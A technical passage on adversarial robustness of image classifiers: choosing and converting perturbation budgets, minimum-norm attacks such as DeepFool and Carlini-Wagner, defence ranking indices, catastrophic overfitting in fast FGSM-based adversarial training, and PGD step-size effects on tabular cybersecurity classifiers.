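Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, partly on the same networks as in the main results. With ten iterations, five stages of two steps succeeded on 3.4 percentage points more images on average than two stages of five. With 50 iterations, the four arrangements they tried differed by less than 0.1 points on every network. On six ImageNet networks not used in these experiments, SDM's average lead over Auto-PGD was 1.24 points. For new architectures or datasets, they suggest starting from their published values and tuning them with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that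 uses earlier trials to choose the next one.

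## Choosing the perturbation budget

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, but the user still has to set ε. Searching can't find the right value, because ε determines which changes count as small. The user has to justify the choice from the data, human perception or agreement among researchers.

### Where the usual values come from

Goodfellow and colleagues based their smallest budget on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image stores 256 levels per pixel and discards finer detail. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if the difference is too small for the camera or file to record. The 0.007 in their panda example is the size of the smallest bit after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. Strictly, the argument covers only changes smaller than one level, since a change of a full level survives storage. But it sets a scale that doesn't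 depend on any model or attack, and undefended networks already fail at that scale. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted max-norm attack on Inception v3 needed an average change of 0.004, or about one level.

Goodfellow and colleagues also justify their budget of 0.25 on MNIST. Each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. If ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, a change of 0.25 leaves ink at 0.75 or above and paper at 0.25 or below, so rounding each pixel recovers the original. But this reasoning applies to every ε below 0.5, so it doesn't explain why they chose 0.25 in particular. They describe the preprocessing for CIFAR-10 but give no reason for their budget of 0.1 on that dataset.

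Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to budgets of 16 or less on the 0-to-255 scale because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and because the attacks already cause many errors at that size. Only the first reason helps decide which changes ought to be harmless, since the second is a matter of convenience.

Later work has chosen budgets more by habit. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and many evaluations have used these values since. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the MNIST training at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that it failed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because the distortion is then clearly visible. But rounding pixels to 0 or 1 would still undo most changes at 0.4, so the failure there may be due more to the training method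 than to the data.

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the max norm, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm. They added the condition that no change within the budget should alter an image's true label. This rules out very large budgets but gives no basis for choosing between 4/255 and 8/255 if both meet it. The largest budget that meets the condition also differs from image to image. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) enlarged small adversarial changes to digits and found that the result could actually become a different digit.

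Some researchers instead set ε by its effect on a network:

- Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found no general rule for choosing FGSM's ε, so they used the smallest value that made a network misclassify 90% of images.
- *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raises ε until an undefended network's accuracy falls below 1%. In one of its settings this gave 0.024 in the max norm and 0.78 in the Euclidean norm.
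- *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) chooses ε separately for each model, so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy.

The 50% rule is useful for comparing attacks on one network, because differences are hard to see when every attack succeeds or every attack fails. It can't rank defences by accuracy, since it gives all of them about the same accuracy by design.

### Converting ε between pixel scales

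If preprocessing replaces each pixel x with (x − m)/s, a change δ becomes δ/s, because the shift m cancels when subtracting two images. Max-norm and Euclidean budgets must therefore be divided by s, while a count of changed pixels stays the same. The table converts 8/255 to four scales and shows how large a change "ε = 0.1" allows on each. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

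| Input scale | 8/255 becomes | "ε = 0.1" allows, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 25.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 12.75 |
| Standardised, s = 0.25 | 0.125 | 6.4 |

A change of 0.1 disappears when the image is rounded to 8 bits if pixels run from 0 to 255, but it is three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget if they run from 0 to 1. The well-known budget of 0.007 is also ambiguous. One 8-bit level is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.007 is nearly two levels on the first scale and close to one on the second.

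Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.1 is harder to convert to a fraction of the pixel range, because it applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the preprocessing only rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of 0.25, the budget corresponds to 12.75/255. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, as some preprocessing does, no single factor can convert the budget.

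The step size and the limits of the valid range need to be converted along with ε. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. Code that still clips to the range from 0 to 1 would turn every black pixel mid-grey, a change far outside any normal budget. Standardisation often uses a different s for each colour channel, and then a single ε allows changes of different sizes to red, green and blue. Evaluators can avoid these problems by making the preprocessing the network's first layer and attacking the original pixels.

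Euclidean budgets also depend on the size of the image. The usual values are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. A Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.0090. A change of 3.0 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph moves each by 0.0077, so the ImageNet budget allows a slightly smaller change per value even though it is six times larger.

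Foolbox divides all distances by the width of the allowed pixel range, which removes one source of confusion. But Rauber and colleagues also included mean squared change as a distance measure, and a Euclidean change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is about 0.00008 by that measure.

### Attacks that find the distance themselves

Minimum-norm attacks avoid the choice of ε by returning a distance for each image. DeepFool finds this distance by treating the network as linear. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest Euclidean change that reaches the decision boundary is

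r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, then r = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The classifier determines both the direction and the length of the step.

A neural network is only approximately linear, so DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class k as

|Z_k − Z_y| / ‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_y‖₂

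where y is the original label, and moves towards the nearest. In the max norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute entries, and every value moves by the resulting distance in the direction of the sign. DeepFool then takes sign steps much like FGSM's, but calculates their length from the network.

DeepFool has one numerical setting, an overshoot. Its steps often end exactly on the decision boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total change by 1.02 to cross it. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, but it is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

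On a LeNet trained on MNIST, DeepFool's average max-norm change was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for FGSM, both measured relative to the largest pixel value. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods because FGSM used the same ε for every image, so easy images received the large change that harder ones needed.

Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack minimises a weighted sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max_{i≠t} Zᵢ − Z_t, −κ)

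The second term falls as the target class t gains on its strongest rival, and the constant c sets the weight of this term relative to the size of the change. Suppose κ = 0 and changing a single input value by δ leaves the rival ahead by 1 − 10δ, so that the smallest successful change is 0.1. For δ below 0.1, the sum is δ² + c(1 − 10δ), which is smallest at δ = 5c. The attack therefore stops at 0.05 and fails when c = 0.01, but reaches 0.1 when c = 0.02.

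In exact arithmetic, any larger c would also give 0.1. In practice, a large c makes gradient descent move too quickly towards the target class and end with a bigger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists the settings that this attack needs in place of ε: the initial c, the number of search rounds, the iterations per round, the learning rate and the confidence κ. Most of these affect only the search, but a positive κ increases the distance that even a perfect attack would find, because it requires the target class's score to exceed every other class's score by a margin.

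### Searching for the smallest successful ε

When Foolbox searches for the shortest FGSM step that changes the label, it computes the gradient once and then runs one forward pass for each length it tries. The search has its own settings, which matter because the model may be wrong at only some step lengths. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the model was wrong only between 0.03 and 0.06. Trying multiples of 0.02 finds an error at 0.04, but trying multiples of 0.07 finds none. A binary search that starts at 0.1 also finds none, because the label does not change at 0.1 and the search then tries only longer steps.

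Carlini and Wagner gave FGSM and I-FGSM the same advantage when comparing them with their own max-norm attack. For each image they searched for the smallest successful ε, keeping I-FGSM's step size at 1/256. The table shows the average distance on the 0-to-1 scale, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

| Data and target class | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
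| MNIST, easiest | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 | 0.019 |

With a search over ε, I-FGSM performed almost as well as the more elaborate attack, and better in one case. FGSM, which searches along a single line, often failed at every ε.

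### Rankings that change with ε

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks to test whether the customary budgets rank defences reliably. They measured 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and 10 defended ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. They used four norms: the max norm, the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute changes and the count of changed values.

Some robustness curves crossed. At the customary Euclidean budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against max-norm attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more robust. Under the max norm, only one of the pairs compared, two ImageNet networks, switched ranks above the customary budget.

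They also ranked the networks by AutoAttack's results at ten budgets. Under the Euclidean norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. Under the max norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two.

A move of two places in the ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. At 4/255, four of the ImageNet networks scored between 51.3% and 53.9%, so a change of one or two points could reorder them, and a score based on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Only one pair of networks swapped order above the customary max-norm budget, so most of the max-norm changes probably occurred at smaller budgets. The Euclidean result is more convincing because moving five places among 20 networks usually takes a larger difference in accuracy.

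### Building an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks

The accuracy of a robustness curve depends on the attacks used to produce it, so Scionis and colleagues combined seven minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They also ran attacks from random starting points and towards likely wrong classes. One of the seven was a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure.

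Scionis and colleagues chose the combination with an automatic procedure. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra computation for an attack already chosen, most improves AttackBench's optimality index per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They used 17 of the networks to build ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the ensembles on the other 13 networks.

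The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13 networks. The middle columns count the networks on which the ensemble was at least as strong.

| Norm | Whole curve | Customary ε | Average difference in robust accuracy at customary ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack stronger by 0.2 points |
| Euclidean norm | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | ensemble stronger by 1.5 points |
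| Sum of absolute changes | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | ensemble stronger by 0.6 points |

AutoAttack therefore remains slightly stronger in the setting most papers report, the max norm at the customary budget. The whole-curve comparison may also understate its strength. AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, as it is when it flattens near zero, those lines lie above it and make the attack look weaker.

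The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the ensembles can't properly test defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack for such cases.

### Ranking defences without choosing ε

Scionis and colleagues score a defence over its whole robustness curve with their Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved against the ensemble. These distances define an imaginary best network, and a defence's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary network's curve.

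Suppose the smallest changes that make network A misclassify two images are 0.02 and 0.08. For network B they are 0.04 and 0.05, and for the imaginary network 0.04 and 0.08. The area under each network's curve equals its average distance, which is 0.05 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.06 for the imaginary network. A therefore scores 83% (0.05/0.06) and B scores 75% (0.045/0.06). Yet at ε = 0.03, B classifies both images correctly and A only one.

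Using the index therefore means weighting all budgets equally instead of choosing ε, and a few images with very large distances can raise a network's score. Every network's area is divided by the same number, so ranking networks by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by average smallest change. Rauber and colleagues also use this average and trace it back to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper. Adding a network to the comparison may change the others' scores but not their order.

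On CIFAR-10 under the max norm, the network with the highest DOI, 87.7%, ranked third at a budget of 8/255. The choice of norm mattered more, since the same network ranked 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 under the other three norms. In the Euclidean pair whose curves crossed, the network that trailed by 12 points at the usual budget had a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%.

### The case for a fixed ε

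A stated budget makes a claim of robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, such claims are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a defence is said to resist Euclidean changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example counts against that claim only if it falls within the limit. A common budget also lets Croce and colleagues compare more than 120 evaluations on the same terms.

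Testing one budget can save computation too, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. Under the max norm, it averaged from 192 queries per image on the weakest of the 13 test networks to 6,691 on one of the strongest. But this advantage is now small for strong defences, because Scionis and colleagues' ensemble produces a whole curve of accuracy against budget with 4,000 queries. At the customary max-norm budget, its accuracy estimates were within 0.6 points of AutoAttack's on all eight CIFAR-10 test networks and within 1.5 points on the five ImageNet ones.

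Testing at a fixed budget can also overstate the robustness of a defence trained at the same value. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that budget, and a score at 0.3 alone would not show this drop.

Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model with a justified bound, and also for a curve over budgets that extends until the attack succeeds on every image. The stated ε matters most when the application determines it, for example when a sensor's precision limits what an attacker can change. An average over all budgets could then favour a defence that is better only against changes the attacker can't make. If ε comes only from convention, the curve deserves more weight than any single point on it.

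## Fixed-step attacks in adversarial training

When a network is already finished, poor attack settings distort only its score. Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images, so the settings also shape the network's weights. The aim is a minimum over weights of a maximum over input changes:

minimise over w: Σ max J(w, x + δ, y), with the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training images. For each batch, the attack holds the weights fixed and searches for the inner maximum. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss at the points the attack found.

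One-step attacks are attractive in adversarial training because generating the adversarial examples takes most of the computation. Seven-step PGD needs eight forward and backward passes per image, seven for the attack and one to update the weights, while FGSM needs two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured a similar ratio on CIFAR-10, where one epoch (a pass through the training data) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

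For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact inner maximum in one step, and the training loss becomes log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)). Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to an ordinary penalty on large weights, except that the effect of the adversarial loss on the weights fades once the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁. In a neural network, FGSM only approximates the maximum, and training can make the approximation worse.

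### The 2014 result

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with an equal mixture of two losses:

½ J(w, x, y) + ½ J(w, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, y)), y)

At ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made on an undefended network. A network trained instead with random noise, which added +ε or −ε to each pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

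All of these tests used a single step of the same length as in training, so they provide little evidence about attacks that stop at shorter distances or recompute the gradient. According to Kim and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained with one-step attacks had almost no accuracy against PGD.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed one weakness in adversarial training. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the weight update treats the adversarial image as fixed and doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights change.

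### How one-step training collapses

One-step training can fail suddenly, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded an example in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, where they trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

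The network can lower its loss at the trained distance in two ways. It can become more robust along the whole path from the original image, or it can bend the loss so that only the far end is safe. Training rewards both equally, because it never looks at the points in between. Suppose that after a step of t/255 in the FGSM direction, the true class's logit leads its strongest rival by 1 − t + 0.14t²:

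| Step length | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the true class | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.76 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Model's answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The slope at the original image is −1, so FGSM's linear approximation gives the correct class a lead of −7 after the full step. The actual lead is 1.96, higher than on the original image. The loss there is low, so training hardly changes the weights, but PGD with steps of 2/255 immediately finds a misclassified image.

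Real networks behave much like this. In *SORA*, a collapsed network's accuracy was low against FGSM steps of 2/255 and high against steps of 6/255, a pattern the paper calls epsilon overfitting. Kim and colleagues' images, which the network classifies correctly after the full step but misclassifies partway through it, first appeared at epoch 22 of one run. They disappeared at epoch 45, when accuracy under PGD recovered, and returned for good after epoch 72. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that small changes fooled a network more effectively than large ones after a collapse, and suggests that the network has formed a new decision boundary around the altered images.

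### The random start and the step of 1.25ε

Wong and colleagues made one-step training work by starting from a random point u inside the budget, a method known as RS-FGSM:

δ = Clip(u + α · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x + u, y)))

They recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255. The table shows their results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The third column is the root-mean-square change per value, calculated from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

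| Start | Step α | Typical change per value | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8/255 | 0.00% |

Robustness collapsed at every step size above 11/255, but stopping training early preserved part of it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. With a step size of 16/255, this left the model with 40.38% robust accuracy.

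"Fast is better than free" concluded that training with RS-FGSM is as effective as training with PGD. Its MNIST results support this. At ε = 0.3, robust accuracy was 88.77% with RS-FGSM and 89.90% with PGD, and exact verification of small networks at ε = 0.1 gave 96.8% and 96.7% respectively. The claim is too strong for CIFAR-10, where seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, more than four points higher than RS-FGSM.

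Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety. Plain FGSM changes nearly every input value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD examples after setting every change to +ε or −ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training did not need variety within the ε budget.

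Their own explanation is that the random start makes the change smaller. With α = 1.25ε, a value that starts at 0.8ε and moves up is clipped at ε, while one that starts at −0.8ε reaches only 0.45ε. If the smaller change helps, a smaller step without randomness should work as well, and it did. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.35% at 7/255 and 36.35% at 8/255, while RS-FGSM reached 45.60%.

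But length alone can't be the cause, because the PGD examples pushed to ±ε were as long as the budget allows. Long changes seem to do harm when their whole direction comes from a single gradient measured at the start. The random start only raises the budget at which the problem appears. Plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 RS-FGSM fell to 0%.

### What the remedies do to the step

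Later methods either choose the length of the step more carefully or change the network so that a long step is safe.

| Method | Step length | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | fixed, 1.25ε | random start, clipped to ε |
| Kim and colleagues | shortest tested length that causes an error | random start |
| N-FGSM | fixed | wider noise, no clipping to ε |
| Gradient alignment | fixed | penalty on a bent loss |
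| Adaptive similarity step size | set for each image | compares noise with gradient |
| *SORA* | set for each batch from curvature | random length for each value |

Kim and colleagues split the FGSM step into equally spaced checkpoints and run the network at each. Training uses the checkpoint nearest the original input that causes an error, or the full step if none does. This directly addresses the loss's curvature along the step, but requires one extra forward pass per checkpoint.

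N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget ε and doesn't clip the result to ε. The budget limits only what an attacker may do at test time, so training can use larger changes. With noise up to 2ε and a step of ε, for example, the typical change would be 1.53ε. If such training stays stable, the advice to keep changes short is incomplete.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment, or GradAlign, keeps the full step and adds a training penalty when the input gradients at x and at a random nearby point differ in direction. If the two gradients always point the same way, the loss is close to linear inside the budget and one step is enough. The penalty makes each training step considerably slower.

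Other methods set the step length separately for each image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by gradient size. As the step grew, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients, which supports using shorter steps for those images. According to *SORA*, *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (2025) instead sets the length from the similarity between an image's starting noise and its gradient direction.

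Another remedy, from *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), keeps the attack unchanged but replaces the training loss with an upper bound on it. If the attack changes the logits by Δz, the bound is J(w, x, y) + Δz · ∇_zJ + ¼‖Δz‖₂², which penalizes any large change in the logits, even a harmless one.

### *SORA*: estimating the length from curvature

*SORA* uses the curved approximation introduced with FGSM, whose best step length is ‖g‖₁/|c| when c, the second derivative along the sign direction p, is negative. Training already computes one gradient g at the start of the step, and can get another, g′, at the end almost for free while updating the weights. After a step of length α, p · g′ is about ‖g‖₁ + αc, which puts the peak at α/(1 − p · g′/‖g‖₁). *SORA* averages the ratio p · g′/‖g‖₁ over recent batches, calls the average v, and sets

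α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v))

When the loss is linear, v is 1 and the step is at its maximum, which is 16/255 at the usual budget. The step falls to about 10/255 at v = 0.5 and about 5/255 at v = 0. Each value then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*.

*SORA* used the same settings on every dataset, and its lead was largest where other one-step methods failed. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it led N-FGSM by only about three points, 18.56% to 15.52%. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the adaptive rule barely changed it.

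In the paper's test on PathMNIST, the curvature rule mattered far more than the random step lengths. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random lengths lowered it only to 45.35%. The paper nevertheless attributes collapse in large part to a lack of variety in the steps.

### The 2026 benchmark

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than 20 methods using the same network, 100 epochs of training, no extra data and three runs each. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information from the attack.

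| Training method | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| RS-FGSM | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| Kim and colleagues | 51.5% | 38.3% ± 1.6 | 35 min |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

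N-FGSM matched GradAlign in about a third of the time, and LIET came within half a point of PGD training. RS-FGSM varied so much between runs that a single good result is weak evidence of its performance. Kim and colleagues' method scored 13 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD, while the others scored four to six points lower. A test with fixed-step PGD alone would therefore have ranked it well above RS-FGSM instead of below.

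Plain FGSM scores 37% here rather than zero because Pan and Yao test the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and they average the weights over recent training steps. The scores therefore measure each method at its best checkpoint, not whether training later collapsed. Pan and Yao also report 44.3% for PGD training without weight averaging, but that is not a fair comparison for one-step methods that use averaging.

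### A hidden trigger or drifting weights?

Most of the work so far attributes collapse to curvature in the loss. This fits the timing in *SORA*'s experiments, where the agreement between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so collapse doesn't require a deep network. Two papers from 2026 instead look for the cause in the network's weights, but their findings conflict.

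In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which gives a preset answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. They argue that the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger and that the network learns to infer the class from it through a separate pathway. Label leaking, where a network infers the label from the attack, is a milder form of the same behavior. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) had already traced collapse to features that separate the classes but don't survive an attack.

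Their evidence comes mainly from changing the training. They trained with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget, and accuracy under ten-step PGD ended at 0.00%. Penalizing whatever the perturbations of one class had in common raised this to 33.99%, and a separate penalty on weights far from their layer's average raised it to 36.21%. Both results fit the trigger account, but either penalty might also work by keeping the loss closer to linear. The trigger account also doesn't easily explain why the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after a collapse, since they are supposed to carry a signal for each class.

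In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting is a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under the same attack. On the straight line from the averaged weights to the weights after the collapse, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% either way, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

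The loss is less flat than this suggests. Pan's training smooths the labels heavily, with a factor of 0.4, so a perfect network has a loss of about 1.44, and one that guesses evenly among the ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Around a loss of 1.8, a variation of 7.5% either way covers nearly a third of that range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy double during a collapse, which suggests that the network may gain something from the move and not just drift. Pan's argument for random drift assumes no steady pull in one direction, but Pan reports such a pull in plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements.

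The account does lead to a usable fix. When accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best, Pan resets the weights to their running average. With this reset, a new one-step method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and didn't collapse in any of four runs, while two of four runs without it collapsed. But the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs, so the evidence for it is weaker than those counts suggest. The threshold is also set by hand, and results are sensitive to it. On the same run, a threshold of 8 points ended at 50.61% and a threshold of 10 at 7.94%. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lose accuracy too.

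Pan's checkpoints also show that a weak attack can hide a collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Three such steps move a value by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget, so detecting a collapse requires more steps.

The two accounts differ most clearly on where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect it is in a small set of extreme weights. Pan took the blocks of weights that had changed most, about a fifth of all blocks, and restored them to their healthy values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far short of the original 40.9%. This suggests that the damage is spread through the network, but it isn't decisive, because Pan restored whole blocks rather than individual extreme weights, and the two papers used different budgets and training methods. Restoring only the extreme weights in a collapsed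 network would be a fairer test.

GradAlign could provide a similar test of the bent-loss explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that it prevents collapse even at large budgets, but training with it collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255. The penalty weight or the training schedule may explain the difference. If the gradients stayed aligned throughout such a collapse, a bent loss could not be its cause. If they lost alignment first, the penalty was probably too weak.

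## Using the attacks outside image classification

In July 2026, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reported that ten-step PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM to classifiers that detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic. Both attacks had the same budgets, so PGD should have been at least as strong. The paper attributes the result to how PGD behaves on standardised tabular data, but the step size is a more likely explanation, given the paper's own numbers.

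### A step size that could not reach the budget

The classifiers are small neural networks with two hidden layers. One uses 48 features of a website's address and page structure. The other uses 43 features of a network connection from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of normal and malicious traffic. The researchers standardised every feature, so ε = 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 standard deviations. They tested ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.3 and averaged the accuracy over that range to get a robustness index:

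RI = (1/0.3) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3

For a given model, a higher index means a weaker attack. The researchers then varied α while keeping the number of steps at ten. The second and third columns of the table can be calculated from α alone, and the last column gives the index on UNSW-NB15.

| Attack | Maximum displacement | Nonzero budgets within reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
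| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |

The condition Nα ≥ ε, introduced with iterative FGSM, predicts this pattern. Ten steps can reach the largest budget, 0.3, only if α is at least 0.03. PGD was weaker than FGSM at all three step sizes below that value and stronger at both step sizes above it. Doubling α from 0.05 to 0.10 hardly changed the index, because ten steps of 0.05 could already reach every budget. The index on the phishing data also fell steadily as α rose.

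The gap between 0.724 and 0.713 is too small to mean much by itself, since FGSM's index on UNSW-NB15 differed by more than that between the paper's main results (0.692) and this experiment (0.713). The fall from 0.776 to 0.679 is much larger.

PGD's step size should handicap it at large budgets, not small ones. At ε = 0.3, ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. At ε = 0.033, a feature that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge on the fourth step and stays there, because clipping removes only the movement beyond the edge. The researchers instead explain their results by saying that clipping stops PGD from reaching the edge at small budgets, and that the ten steps add up to the whole budget at ε = 0.3.

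An earlier study by the same researchers allows a rough check. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, also used ten steps of 0.01. Their phishing classifier had an accuracy of 91% without an attack. At ε = 0.3, it had 30% under FGSM and about 72% under PGD. If PGD makes no progress beyond a displacement of 0.10, its accuracy should fall to 72% by ε = 0.10 and then stay level. With a straight-line fall, the index would be

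⅓ · (0.91 + 0.72)/2 + ⅔ · 0.72 ≈ 0.75

The paper gives 0.76 in the text and 0.72 in a table. If FGSM also leaves 72% accuracy at ε = 0.10 and accuracy then falls linearly to 30%, its index would be 0.61, which is consistent with the reported 0.61 to 0.62.

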